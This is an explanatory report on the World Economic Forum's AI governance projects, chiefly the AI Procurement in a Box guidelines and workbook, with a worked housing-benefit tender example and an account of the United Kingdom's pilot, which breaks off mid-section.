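# The World Economic Forum's AI governance projects: procurement guidelines, board toolkits and their effect on practice

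## The World Economic Forum and how its AI projects are made

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a private, non-profit foundation under Swiss law, best known for the meeting of political and business leaders it holds each January in Davos. Klaus Schwab founded it in 1971 as a management conference for European executives. It began inviting politicians in 1974 and took its present name in 1987. Since 2017 the Forum has also brought companies, governments, academics and civil society groups together to write guidance on artificial intelligence. The results include guidelines for governments that buy AI, a toolkit for company boards, frameworks for facial recognition and health chatbots, and papers on generative AI and on AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision). The guidance is voluntary, and its effect on what governments and companies do depends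 partly on who makes it and how.

### What the Forum is, who pays for it and who runs it

The Forum's description of itself as the international organisation for public-private cooperation is a little misleading. It is not an international organisation in international law, according to the Austrian Parliament's briefing paper *Das Weltwirtschaftsforum* (2026). Governments set up bodies such as the World Health Organization by treaty, and a treaty can bind its members. The Forum has no such treaty. Switzerland recognised it in 2015 as an "other international body", a status that brings certain privileges only in Switzerland. The Forum cannot pass a rule, inspect a company or fine anyone.

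Most of the Forum's money comes from business. Around 1,000 companies pay to be members or partners, and governments add some grants. The typical member is a multinational with yearly sales above $5 billion. The fee scale cited by the Austrian Parliament dates from 2005, so today's prices may well be higher. Basic membership then cost 42,500 Swiss francs a year, sending the company's head to Davos cost about 18,000 more, and the upper tiers of partnership cost 250,000 or 500,000. Companies in the upper tiers get an active part in the Forum's initiatives, which include the AI projects, and this is one reason critics doubt the Forum's impartiality. Donors can also give money for a particular purpose, which the Forum records separately as restricted funds under the rules in its *Financial statements*.

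Business support for the World Economic Forum has held up, with the number of partners growing by 5% in the latest reporting year to a record 973, according to the president's preface to its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026). The Forum also reports having more than 1,000 staff, six offices and 11 centres, each with its own theme.

The Forum's leadership has turned over almost completely since early 2025. Schwab resigned that spring, after anonymous former employees accused him and his wife, Hilde, of breaching the organisation's governance principles. An internal investigation found no serious misconduct. The interim chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, left later in the year. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug company Roche, took over as co-chairs of the board of trustees.

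Børge Brende, a former Norwegian foreign minister and the Forum's president since 2017, stepped down in February 2026 after the Forum looked into his contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Euronews reported in *Davos forum chief Brende steps down after WEF probes Epstein links* (2026) that the Forum did not describe those contacts. In the Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026), the co-chairs named Alois Zwinggi interim president and chief executive. By September 2026, Zwinggi was signing the annual report without "interim" in his title.

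On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer the chair to Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank. She would start in the second half of March 2027, and Fink and Hoffmann stay on until then, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026). Xinhua's word "elected" is slightly early because the bank's ethics committee still has to assess the appointment, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *World Economic Forum offers Lagarde its top job* (2026).

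### The San Francisco centre and its network

The AI work began in San Francisco, where the Forum opened its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2017. The technology policy centre is named after Schwab's phrase for the present wave of digital and biological technologies. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a British lawyer, led its AI projects from that first year. Centres in Japan and India soon followed, according to a Forum release that European Business Magazine carried in early 2025.

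Governments, universities and companies host most of the later centres and choose their themes to suit local needs, and the Forum links the centres to one another. Imperial College London's *New UK Centre for AI-Driven Innovation launched at World Economic Forum* describes the network as one of independent centres. Five centres launched in January 2026. Imperial hosts the one in London, and VivaTech, which runs a technology fair, hosts the one in Paris. In Abu Dhabi, a research institute hosts one and a university hosts another. The state government of Andhra Pradesh in India hosts the fifth.

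That brings the network to 24 centres in 18 countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report*. Some centres have also left. Kazakhstan and two centres in the United States were among the 22 listed in the release of early 2025 but are missing from the map in the 2026 impact report. San Francisco and Japan, where the network began, appear on neither, though San Francisco is still one of the Forum's six offices. This turnover can make it harder to trace the effect of a Forum document, because the centre that ran a trial may no longer be there to answer questions about what happened afterwards.

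The Forum has also moved its AI work between internal centres. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* still listed that work under the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in mid-2025. The list of initiatives at the back of the 2025–2026 annual report now puts it under a separate Centre for AI Excellence, and the network of national centres under a Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation.

### How a project is made

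The project on government purchasing of AI set the pattern, and its stages are easy to follow.

According to *Unlocking Public Sector Artificial Intelligence*, the World Economic Forum's own page for the project, officials often lack the knowledge to judge an AI product and worry about its ethics, so they put off buying or stick to a few suppliers they already know. This diagnosis is sensible, but it also suits companies with AI to sell, since it treats hesitation as part of the problem.

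The Forum borrows many of the people who work on its projects. A company or government lends a member of staff, whom the Forum calls a fellow, and usually keeps paying their salary. In 2018 the United Kingdom became the first country to join the procurement project and agreed to send an official to San Francisco to help write the guidelines, according to Eurasia Review's *UK Partners With World Economic Forum*. The Forum gets labour and expertise cheaply this way, while the lender sees the text early, has a say in it, and may get back an employee who knows the guidance better than any of their colleagues.

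The fellows and the Forum's staff then hold workshops with outside participants. The Forum calls this process "multistakeholder", meaning that companies, governments, academics and civil society groups produce the work jointly, whereas a treaty body would leave it to governments. The mix of participants varies widely. Of the nearly 3,000 people at Davos in 2025, about 1,600 were business executives and a little over 130 came from universities and think tanks, by the Austrian Parliament's count. At the 2024 meeting of the Forum's expert councils, 25% of participants came from business and 35% from academia, according to the Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Readers cannot tell from these figures, or from the word "multistakeholder" on a title page, who drafted what.

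After the workshops, the Forum publishes a draft or first edition, usually with a notice like the one in the network's impact report. That notice describes the findings as the result of a collaborative process that the Forum "facilitated and endorsed", but adds that they do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum or of all its members, so the text does not commit even the Forum itself.

Next, a named organisation pilots the document by applying it to a real decision, and the authors revise the text based on the results. If the pilot goes reasonably well, centres elsewhere adopt the document and adapt it to local law. The Forum gave the network the job of taking the procurement toolkit to other jurisdictions. It also hoped to influence the wider market, and Firth-Butterfield argued when the British partnership began that government buying power could push suppliers to meet the same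 standards in products they sell to everyone else.

The main projects, by year:

- 2019: guidelines for governments that buy AI
- 2020: AI Procurement in a Box, the AI toolkit for boards of directors, the first facial recognition framework and the framework for health chatbots
- 2021: the facial recognition framework for police investigations
- 2023: the AI Governance Alliance
- 2024 and 2025: guidance on generative AI and on AI agents

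### Soft law, and how it can harden

Lawyers call documents like these soft law, meaning guidance, principles or standards that set expectations but that no court or regulator enforces directly. An official can ignore the Forum's procurement guidelines without breaking any law.

A statute, by contrast, applies whether or not the people it covers have agreed to it. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, an employer that uses AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, breaks the law and risks a large fine. Contract terms bind only the parties who sign them. If a city's contract for a parking-enforcement system requires the supplier to report the system's error rate every quarter and the supplier stops, the city can sue.

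Formal technical standards are the hardest to classify. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a voluntary standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and many lawyers would also call it soft law. But national standards bodies vote on such a text under fixed procedures, and they word the requirements so that an outside auditor can check a company against them and certify it. The Forum has no comparable voting procedure, and most of its guidance is too loosely worded to audit.

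Soft law is attractive because it is fast. A working group can publish within a year or so, correct its mistakes in a second edition and offer the same text to twenty countries, while a parliament may need several years to legislate for one. The drawback is that nobody checks whether anyone complies. Soft law can still have legal consequences, though, because other people can give it force that its authors could not.

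The simplest way to make a guideline legally enforceable is to put it in a contract. Suppose a guideline recommends that suppliers disclose what data they used to train a system. A government buyer can copy that sentence into its request for proposals (RFP), the document that describes what it needs and invites suppliers to bid. The winning supplier's answer then goes into the contract, where a false answer can be a breach and a court can award damages for it. However, the guideline's wording has to be specific enough to enforce. A judge can apply "Disclose the sources of the training data" but has very little to work with if the contract says "Consider fairness throughout the life cycle".

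Legislators also copy wording from outside documents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, revised its non-binding definition of an AI system in 2023, and EU lawmakers put much of the same wording into the AI Act, where it helps decide which products the Act covers. Governments themselves had adopted the OECD's text, an advantage that Forum documents lack. Drafters will use a Forum document in a regulation only if they find it useful.

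The third route is the law of negligence, under which a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Published guidance can serve as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. No statute required radios, and most tug owners did not supply them, but the court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an industry's habits are relevant but not decisive, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt precautions. A company that ignored a well-known AI checklist may therefore have to justify that in court, though following the checklist would not guarantee that it won.

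### Four levels of influence

The Forum cannot compel anyone, so its "influence" could mean anything from a download to a saved life. It helps to separate four levels of influence: output, adoption, changed decisions and changed results.

In a hypothetical case, the Forum publishes a checklist for hospitals that buy AI to read X-rays. The checklist is an output. A regional health authority writes it into its purchasing manual, which is adoption. Through one of the checklist's questions, the authority learns that its preferred supplier tested its system only on adults, so it buys a different system for its children's hospital, which is a changed decision. Over the next two years, doctors there miss fewer fractures than they would have with the first system, which is a changed result.

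Each level requires more evidence than the one before. A copy of the document proves the output, and a copy of the manual proves adoption. Showing that a decision changed requires knowing what the authority would have bought without the checklist, and showing that a result changed requires comparing what happened to patients with what would otherwise have happened. An authority can also adopt a checklist without changing any decision, for example by filing the answers unread, and a single official who has read the checklist can change a purchase without any formal adoption.

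The network's own reporting sometimes mixes outputs with results. The 2026 impact report lists the Kyiv centre's online catalogue of more than 250 government technology projects under the heading "Result", although the catalogue is an output. In the Indian state of Telangana, a centre's training scheme for laboratory workers placed 72% of its students in jobs or internships. This figure doesn't establish that the scheme improved their chances, because it took only 140 of 1,500 applicants, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how many of them would have found work anyway.

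The Serbian centre has a stronger case. It led a reform that replaced paper sick-leave certificates with electronic ones. The Forum's estimate of the saving in administrative costs is wide, at 750 million to 1.8 billion dinars a year (roughly $7.5 million to $18 million). But doctors, employers and the state insurance fund now handle sick leave differently, because the centre helped to write a law that made the electronic exchange compulsory.

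## AI Procurement in a Box: what the toolkit asks of a government buyer

The World Economic Forum began its work on government purchasing in November 2018 and published *AI Procurement in a Box*, a free toolkit, in June 2020. Its two main documents are a set of ten guidelines for officials who buy AI and a workbook with a risk questionnaire, sample tender questions and case studies.

### Why AI is harder to buy than ordinary software

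AI Procurement in a Box argues that AI needs separate guidance because buying it is rarely as simple as buying, for example, payroll software. A council that buys payroll software knows the software must pay each employee the right amount on the right day, and it can check that before paying the supplier.

Buyers often don't know what to ask for, because new products appear constantly and an official may not realise that AI could help. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which supervises the garages that carry out annual car tests, invited bids for digital help with its work. It learned what AI could do only from reading the bids, according to a case study in the World Economic Forum's workbook.

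Performance also depends on the buyer's data. A payroll program works much the same way in any town, but a system that predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent is trained on the council's records of past cases. If those records are poor, the predictions will be poor too, however good the supplier is.

The system's performance may change after the council has bought it. The guidelines attribute this to AI's ability to keep learning from new data, but that explains only some cases. Many systems stay fixed until the supplier retrains them, and these can become less accurate too. If rents jump, a model trained on last year's cases will make more mistakes.

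Finally, suppliers usually know much more than buyers, and officials may be unable to trace how a system reached a result. This is a bigger problem for a government than for a shop whose sales are rising, because a government has to justify its decisions to the people it turns down.

Most of these problems also affect large conventional IT projects to some degree. AI differs most clearly in its dependence on data, which several of the guidelines cover.

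### Who wrote the toolkit

Five people led the writing of the workbook. Eddan Katz ran the project for the Forum. Sabine Gerdon was a fellow from the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, and Julián Torres Santeli came from the Canadian AI practice of the consultancy Deloitte. Emilie LeGrand was a student fellow from McGill University, and Gordon Morrison directed government affairs at Splunk, which sells data-analysis software. A fellow from the software company Salesforce also worked on the guidelines, and Splunk helped run the workshops. According to the Forum's overview of the project, more than 200 participants contributed over 15 months.

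Deloitte, Salesforce and Splunk sell to governments, which gave them useful experience and an interest in the outcome. Three of the four text boxes in the guidelines describe Google's products or practices, and a diagram of good data management comes from Deloitte. One of the workbook's five case studies is Splunk's advice on adding AI to a contract with an existing supplier, without a separate AI procurement. The three guidelines this advice treats as key for such cases do not include those on accountability and fair competition.

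Some of the toolkit's advice can cost suppliers money. AI Procurement in a Box tells buyers to prefer open standards, to demand access to their own data and to choose a product without AI if it would work better.

The ten guidelines barely changed after the World Economic Forum published the draft, *Guidelines for AI Procurement*, in September 2019. Trials and workshops then showed that officials needed more practical help, so the team wrote the workbook. The team also added to the guidelines a list of risk factors and a principle on access to data.

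### Before the tender: guidelines 1 to 3

**Guideline 1** is to describe the problem and leave the solution to the bidders. A hospital that asks for a neural network to predict missed appointments will get bids for neural networks. If it says that one patient in eight misses an appointment and asks for help reducing that number, a bidder may offer text-message reminders, which could be cheaper and work better. This kind of tender also helps start-ups because it does not favour an established product.

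Buyers should also purchase in stages where they can, and test prototypes before they commit. The guidelines cite the GovTech Catalyst, a British scheme in which public bodies submitted problems and experts shortlisted 15. Five companies could then receive up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks, and the best two could receive up to £500,000 each to develop a product within a year.

But open-ended bids are hard to compare. The vehicle agency had to find a way to score bids on price when the work, and so the price, might change during the project. In *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*, a commentary on the 2019 draft, the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells suggested that each country design one standard procedure for approaching the AI market, so that public bodies don't each have to invent their own.

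**Guideline 2** is to define the public benefit and assess the risks before issuing the tender. The tender should mention AI only if there are strong signs that AI would help. It should state what success and failure would mean for the public. The workbook's example of a failure is an unemployment benefit system that turns away people who qualify.

For the early risk assessment, the buyer works out who would use the system, whom it would affect and how it could do harm through error, bias or unexpected use. The buyer plans a response to each risk and puts someone with decision-making power in charge of it. The assessment should include a go/no-go decision. The buyer includes the findings in the tender and asks bidders to explain how they would reduce the risks. Nobody can assess a system fully before choosing it, so the buyer repeats the assessment at later decision points.

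The timing may be the most useful part of this advice, because dropping a project costs little before the tender, but officials have strong reasons to carry on once the supplier has a contract and staff have been trained. Sanchez-Graells doubted that buyers or bidders could foresee every risk, and recommended that governments start with uses that have little effect on individual rights. "Public benefit" is also hard to turn into a criterion for scoring bids under EU law, so he thought the contract should let the buyer stop the project at little or no cost.

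**Guideline 3** is to fit the purchase into the government's wider AI strategy and to talk to agencies that have already tried to buy AI, including those that failed. Agencies with the same need might also buy together and get a better price.

### Writing the tender: guidelines 4 to 6

**Guideline 4** is to review the relevant laws and codes of practice and cite them in the tender. Sanchez-Graells found this odd because a law applies to a supplier whether or not the tender mentions it. A council also could not list every rule that binds a foreign bidder, and bidders might later claim that they relied on the council's list.

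The same guideline covers trade secrets. Information about how government works should be open unless there is an exceptional reason to withhold it, such as national security. If a supplier has a good case for secrecy, the buyer can look for a compromise, such as partial disclosure. Sanchez-Graells thought this fell well short of what buyers need, because lawyers still disagree about how to balance a supplier's secrets against a citizen's right to an explanation.

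**Guideline 5** is to find out, before spending time on a tender, whether the necessary data exist and who may use them. The buyer should also make clear who is accountable for the data. Bidders can write better proposals if they see some of the data, so the buyer may give them a representative sample. In return, bidders sign a promise to use the sample only for the bid, delete it by a fixed date and confirm the deletion in writing.

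The principle added in 2020 covers the data in the finished system. The buyer needs access to the data that go into the system and the results that come out, and should try to secure ownership of both in the contract. A buyer without these rights can't check the system properly and may struggle to change suppliers. Sanchez-Graells, who saw only the draft, already considered this guideline the strongest of the ten, but thought most public bodies were not ready to follow it.

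**Guideline 6** is to tell bidders about flaws in the data, which may have gaps, come from an unreliable source or leave out part of the population. Suppose a council has good records only of claims made online. A system trained on them will have learned almost nothing about older tenants who apply by post. The council should disclose this in the tender and ask bidders how they would deal with it.

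A buyer without the skills to check its data can give bidders basic facts, such as the number of records and missing values, and require the supplier to carry out a full check. This is practical, but the supplier then judges whether the data are good enough for its own product, and it has little reason to say they aren't if it wants the contract to go ahead.

### Choosing a supplier: guidelines 7 and 8

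**Guideline 7** is to put together a diverse team with a wide range of skills. The buyer's team should cover the policy area, machine learning, data engineering, procurement, ethics and human rights, and bidders should prove that their own staff are qualified. The guidelines point out that many decisions about values come up after the contract is signed, while the supplier is building the system. If a supplier has to choose between missing some urgent claims and flagging too many, someone on the government's side needs to understand the choice and make it.

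**Guideline 8** is to make the supplier and the buyer accountable for what the system does. Public bodies should not justify decisions about people's rights with systems they can't explain. The contract should state who is responsible for unexpected harm. Suppliers should hand over documents on the training data, the factors that most affect the results and the tests they have run. In some cases, the buyer could also require suppliers to allow independent audits.

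The workbook's checklist is more specific. It includes questions on whether the tender requires a way for people to appeal AI-driven decisions, whether users will always know they are dealing with a machine, and whether the tender encourages bidders to choose the least complex system that will do the job.

Explainability and accuracy can conflict. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, is easy to explain but may predict less well than a neural network, whose workings are hard to follow. The guidelines describe this conflict but don't resolve it, and their advice on it breaks off mid-sentence: "Given these challenges you should think carefully about."

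The guidelines suggest a way to ease the problem: an official may not need to know exactly how a model reached its result if the supplier can show which data and factors mattered most and what checks the model went through. That may be enough to audit the system as a whole, but a tenant who wants to challenge one decision needs to know what counted in that case, and general documents on the model won't supply that.

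### After the purchase: guidelines 9 and 10

**Guideline 9** is to keep the supplier involved after delivery. The buyer and supplier should agree on how to monitor the system's accuracy and how often to update it. The contract should cover training for staff, including non-technical staff, and require enough documentation for an outside firm to maintain or audit the system. Without these terms, the buyer may have to go back to the original supplier for every repair, at whatever price it charges.

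Buyers tend to plan for maintenance too late. The vehicle agency had not fully planned for it at the start, and once the technology existed, the agency had to work out with its suppliers how to strengthen its own team. Sanchez-Graells thought the guideline was generally strong and would have put its terms into binding contract conditions or even regulation.

Guideline 9 also covers scoring bidders' ethics, although that happens before the purchase. Bidders should describe how they prevent unfair results and give examples from past projects, with client references. Sanchez-Graells wanted the demand for references removed, because a new company has none and would lose to an established one.

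Guideline 10, the last, is to give all suppliers a fair chance. Buyers should look beyond the usual companies, for example through webinars and open days, and talk to the market early and often. They should also avoid depending on one supplier by using open standards and securing free licences for any technology the supplier owns. Most of this has to happen before or during the tender, so a buyer who worked through the guidelines in order would reach this one too late.

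### The workbook

The World Economic Forum acknowledged on its page introducing the workbook that the guidelines often set out what officials should do but not how to do it. The workbook addresses this mainly through an eight-question questionnaire. The buyer's answers point to numbered requirements in a later part, which contains sample questions to put to suppliers.

| Question for the buyer | Essential requirements | Added by the answer |
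|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the system for an area of public interest? | 1.1 which part of the problem the AI addresses | Yes: more weight on 1.1 |
| 2. Does it use or produce biographical or sensitive data? | 4.2 fit with data ethics rules; 4.3 reducing bias and safety risks | Yes: 4.4 an ethical mindset among the developers |
| 3. Are you comfortable with outside hosting of the data? | 2.2 access to and control of the data | Yes: 3.1 privacy and cybersecurity; 3.2 likely threats |
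| 4. Do you need to understand how it processes the data? | 1.4 why AI is necessary and proportionate; 1.7 accountability for results; 4.1 limits of the data | Yes: 1.2 ready-made or custom; 1.3 algorithms; 1.5 fit with the available data; 7.1 technical standards; 8.1 components |
| 5. Must a human validate the results? | 1.6 attention to all users; 2.3 level of human decision-making; 9.1 preventing drift; 9.2 ease of use for untrained staff | Nothing |
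| 6. Do you have the skills to define and assess performance? | 3.3 testing; 6.1 preventing drift; 9.3 maintenance | No: 3.4 past projects; 4.5 tests for bias over time; 5.2 outside audits; 5.3 records for auditors; 10.1 the supplier's team |
| 7. Are you confident that your data are good? | None | No: 4.1 limits of the data |
| 8. May the supplier add outside data? | None | Yes: 2.1 legal and ethical basis, including consent |

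"Drift" here means a system gradually moves away from its intended purpose or results. The workbook has some slips that can confuse a first-time user. It prints requirement 4.5 as 5.5 and requirement 6.1 as 6.6, and requirements 6.1 and 9.1 have the same wording. It also describes all eight questions as yes/no, but question 5 offers a choice between human validation and automatic output.

The table's structure matters more than these slips. Of the 29 requirements, 14 are essential whatever the buyer answers, and the answers can raise that number to 28. The only requirement that no answer makes essential is 5.1, on how the supplier will make the system's results explainable. This looks like an oversight, given how much of guideline 8 is about explanation. The workbook warns that requirements outside the table may still be essential, but a busy official might not notice that 5.1 is missing.

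Each requirement comes with points to look for in the supplier's reply, 71 in total. A good reply to requirement 4.5, for example, explains how the supplier will check whether error rates differ between groups of people.

The workbook also contains a matrix that helps the buyer choose a type of product based on where the data may be stored and how much the buyer needs to know about the processing.

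| | Processing must be fully transparent | Key elements must be explainable | Buyer need not know the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data must stay on the buyer's infrastructure** | Custom or open-source software on the buyer's infrastructure | The same, with some ready-made components | A ready-made product on the buyer's infrastructure |
| **Some data may go outside** | Custom or open-source software on a mix of the buyer's and outside infrastructure | The same, with some ready-made components | Ready-made products and platforms on a mix of infrastructure |
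| **All data may go outside** | Custom or open-source software on outside infrastructure | The same, with some ready-made components | An online service that the supplier runs |

A buyer can always choose a product from higher up or further left, where it has more control, but the workbook warns that such projects are more likely to run into trouble because they involve more building and less buying.

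### A worked example: housing benefit claims

Suppose an English council pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. New claims wait about five weeks. Officers open them in order of arrival, and some tenants get eviction notices before anyone reads their file. To find urgent claims sooner, the council is considering a tool that would rank the queue. Officers would still decide every claim.

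Under guideline 1, the tender describes the delays and the evictions, and doesn't insist on AI. A simple rule that moves any claim with an eviction notice to the top might solve most of the problem, and under guideline 2 the council has to take such a bid seriously. Suppose, though, that many tenants in trouble don't mention it on the form, so the council still wants to consider AI. It answers the eight questions as follows:

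1. **Public interest: yes.** The workbook gives social assistance as an example of a sensitive area.
2. **Sensitive data: yes.** The claims cover income, family and sometimes disability.
3. **Outside hosting: no.** The council keeps claim files on its own servers.
4. **Need to understand the processing: yes.** A tenant may ask why a claim had to wait.
5. **Human validation: yes.** An officer checks the ranking and can change it.
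6. **Skills to assess performance: no.** The council has no data scientist.
7. **Good data: no.** In the past, officers often moved a claim up the queue because an adviser kept phoning about it.
8. **Outside data: no.** The council doesn't want the supplier to add credit scores.

These answers add 11 requirements to the 14 essential ones. Question 2 adds requirement 4.4, and questions 4 and 6 add five each. The "no" to question 7 adds nothing, because requirement 4.1 is already essential. The council's tender would therefore include 25 of the 29 requirements.

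The four left over are 2.1 on consent, 3.1 and 3.2 on security, and 5.1 on explainable results. A council handling benefit claims would probably want these more than most. The first three drop out because the council, being cautious, said no to outside hosting and outside data. That is partly reasonable, since a council that hosts its own data is responsible for much of the security. But the supplier's engineers may still log in to the council's servers, and faulty software can leak data wherever it runs. The council should add all four, which the workbook allows.

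The council then places the tool on the matrix. The data must stay on the council's infrastructure, so the tool belongs in the top row. Officers need to see the main reasons for a ranking, but perhaps not every line of code, so it belongs in the middle column. The result is custom or open-source software with some ready-made components, on infrastructure that the council controls. This rules out an online subscription service, which might well have been the cheapest bid, so the workbook has changed the decision if the council would otherwise have bought one.

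The council then turns the requirements into tender questions. The sample wording is very general. Requirement 4.1, for instance, asks suppliers which data limitations they have identified and how they will address them. The council can make it more specific by adding what it knows about its own records. One question, based on requirements 4.1 and 4.5, might read:

> In our past cases, claimants with advisers often moved up the queue faster than others in equal need. How will you stop your system from repeating this? Explain how you will measure the share of urgent claims it misses, separately for claimants with and without advisers, before launch and every three months afterwards.

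Another, based on requirements 2.3 and 5.1, might read:

> Show us what an officer will see for one sample claim, including the main reasons for its place in the queue. How can the officer move the claim, how will the system record the change, and how can the claimant ask for a review?

A supplier could answer the first question well by describing a test on old claims whose urgency experienced officers have reassessed. It would be weaker to say that the system is fair because it never sees whether a claimant has an adviser, since the system could learn the same pattern from other details, such as how neatly someone has filled in the form.

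### What the toolkit leaves open

The council chose the three-month interval in the first tender question, and the toolkit contains no audit schedule. Testing should be "ongoing", and requirement 5.2 lets a supplier refuse an outside audit if it explains why. The toolkit also sets no numerical thresholds; buyers should state minimum performance figures where applicable and, if possible, work them out with the bidders. It does not name any use of AI that a government must refuse. The guidelines call for very clear rules on AI in policing and social services, but buyers have to write them.

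AI Procurement in a Box justifies this by proportionality, which means matching the effort to the risk. A spam filter doesn't need the same checks as a system that helps decide whether a child is safe at home. Heavy requirements could also deter small companies and charities, which guideline 10 is supposed to attract.

An Indian case in the workbook supports the toolkit's lack of numerical thresholds. India's patent office required bidders' models to be 75% accurate, but it didn't define accuracy or provide past data for training and testing. It dropped the rule after bidders objected. Even a well-defined figure can mislead. If five in every hundred housing claims are urgent, a tool that marks no claims as urgent is 95% accurate but useless. A single threshold for every government and every kind of system would have been even worse.

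Proportionality is a weaker reason for leaving out firm rules for high-risk systems. "AI Procurement in a Box" could have set light requirements for spam filters and still advised governments never to buy a system for cutting off benefits from a supplier that refuses an audit. It borrows a four-level risk scale from Canada's directive on automated decisions but doesn't attach specific duties to the levels.

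Sanchez-Graells concluded that much of the 2019 draft worked as "an issue-spotting instrument rather than as a guidance tool", and advised other governments to wait before adopting it. The workbook addresses part of this criticism because its questions can go almost directly into a tender, but it doesn't help a council decide how many missed claims are too many.

*Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) studied how far qualified experts could check an AI system against the toolkit's technical criteria and Canada's. It found that both lists were fairly comprehensive and that monitoring is relatively easy once someone has chosen a specific measure, but that it remains hard to track many measures at once or to tell which changes in the data matter. The toolkit leaves the choice of measure to the buyer, and a council that answered "no" to question 6 is poorly equipped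 to make it.

The toolkit applies to purchases, so it also leaves out the AI systems that many public bodies build themselves. The World Economic Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), a review that followed trials in Brazil, cited a study of 142 AI tools in the US federal government, which found that officials had developed more than half of them in-house. The review recommended the same impact assessments for in-house systems as for purchased ones.

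The review also questioned how much protection a human check provides, which affects the council's answer to question 5. Staff may trust a system too much, especially when short of time, or overcorrect for errors they think they have seen. A housing officer with 60 files to read might reasonably start at the top of the ranked list and never reach the bottom. The review's suggestions include training, regular audits and enough time for staff to check properly.

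## The United Kingdom: the first government to use the procurement guidelines

The United Kingdom helped write the Forum's procurement guidelines, tried them before any other government and then published its own version. It is therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether voluntary guidance can change how a government buys AI.

### From draft to official guidance

Britain's fellow at the Forum came from the Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI), the unit that then coordinated the government's AI policy. When the Forum published its draft on 20 September 2019, the Office for AI released a British version with much the same content. Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* (2019) reported that the UK would be the first government to test the guidelines. The pilot was due to start that autumn, and the Office for AI promised to keep updating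 its "living document" as the technology changed, according to Computer Weekly's *Government launches guidelines for AI procurement*. Sanchez-Graells wondered at the time how much anyone could learn from piloting such general guidelines.

The final text, *Guidelines for AI procurement*, came out on 8 June 2020. The Office for AI developed it with the World Economic Forum's San Francisco centre and three British bodies that oversee government technology and purchasing. It is written for central government departments, although councils, police forces and hospitals make many of the purchases that affect people most directly. Those bodies may follow it too.

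Less than nine months passed between the draft and the final text. That is long enough to write a tender and perhaps choose a supplier, but too short to see how an AI system performs over a year or two of use. The pilots could therefore test the advice on preparing a purchase much better than the advice on monitoring and maintenance.

### What the British text kept, moved and left out

The Office for AI kept most of the Forum's ten guidelines but merged some, split others and put them in a new order.

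| Forum guideline | Place in the UK text | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the problem, not the solution | 6 | Names British buying schemes |
| 2. Public benefit and risk | 4 | Benefits must be specific to the purchase |
| 3. Government strategy | 1 | Comes first |
| 4. Laws and codes of practice | 7 | Names British codes |
| 5. Access to data | 3 | Shares a guideline with flaws in the data |
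| 6. Flaws in the data | 3 and 9 | Buyers try to fix flaws before the tender |
| 7. Diverse team | 2 | Comes near the start |
| 8. Accountability | 7 and 8 | Less on challenging decisions |
| 9. After the purchase | 10 | Little change |
| 10. Fair competition | 5 and 8 | Moves forward to the planning stage |

The new order is better because buyers now reach the advice on fair competition before they write the tender. But the PDF edition repeats the heading of guideline 4 above guideline 10, so anyone who skims the headings will miss that the tenth is about looking after the system once it is running.

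The British text also ties the advice to laws that already bind public bodies. The Public Services (Social Value) Act 2012 requires buyers of services to consider wider social and environmental benefits, and the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not release the police from their duty. The UK guidelines tell buyers to ask where a supplier's training data came from. A police force that asks before signing a contract can still choose another supplier if it gets no answer.

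Sanchez-Graells had worried that "public benefit" would be hard to turn into a criterion for scoring bids. The British version partly addresses this concern by requiring that the benefit relate to the particular purchase and that the buyer treat bidders equally, but it doesn't explain how to score the benefit.

The UK version's most important omission is the request that buyers describe how someone could contest an automated decision about their rights or benefits. Sanchez-Graells noted this request in the Forum's draft and called that part naive. The UK version recommends explainable systems mainly so that the buyer's own team can understand the results and another supplier can take over if necessary. Those are good reasons, but they don't help a person who has lost a benefit. Data protection law gave people some rights over fully automated decisions, and the omission didn't reduce those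 rights, but it did make it easier for a department to forget to ask the supplier for an appeals function.

The British text also lacks the list of risk factors that the World Economic Forum added to its own guidelines in 2020. That list includes how sensitive the data are, how many people the system affects and how far humans check its output. It also compares common uses, from spam filters to policing. The British text instead refers buyers to Canada's directive on automated decisions and links to the Forum's toolkit for more detail. This keeps the guidelines short, but busy officials may not follow the link.

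The British text recommends less openness about trade secrets than the Forum's does. The Office for AI encourages buyers to work in the open "where possible" and treats a supplier's secrecy mostly as a matter of who should own the intellectual property. It also suggests that officials approach any AI purchase by asking "how could AI technologies potentially benefit us?" This fits poorly with the advice in guideline 6 to begin with the problem.

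### The pilots

Two public bodies used the guidelines in actual purchases, according to a World Economic Forum release (2020): the Food Standards Agency, which oversees food safety in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. The workbook's acknowledgements list the food agency's head of data and its AI lead, along with two economists from the Better Regulation Executive, the department's unit for simplifying regulation. The department's trial therefore probably took place in that unit.

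Other departments took part in user testing, a weaker form of trial. The team held workshops at the Department for Transport and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to see whether purchasing staff could apply the guidelines and what would help them do so. Some local governments also supported the testing and piloting, according to the World Economic Forum's workbook.

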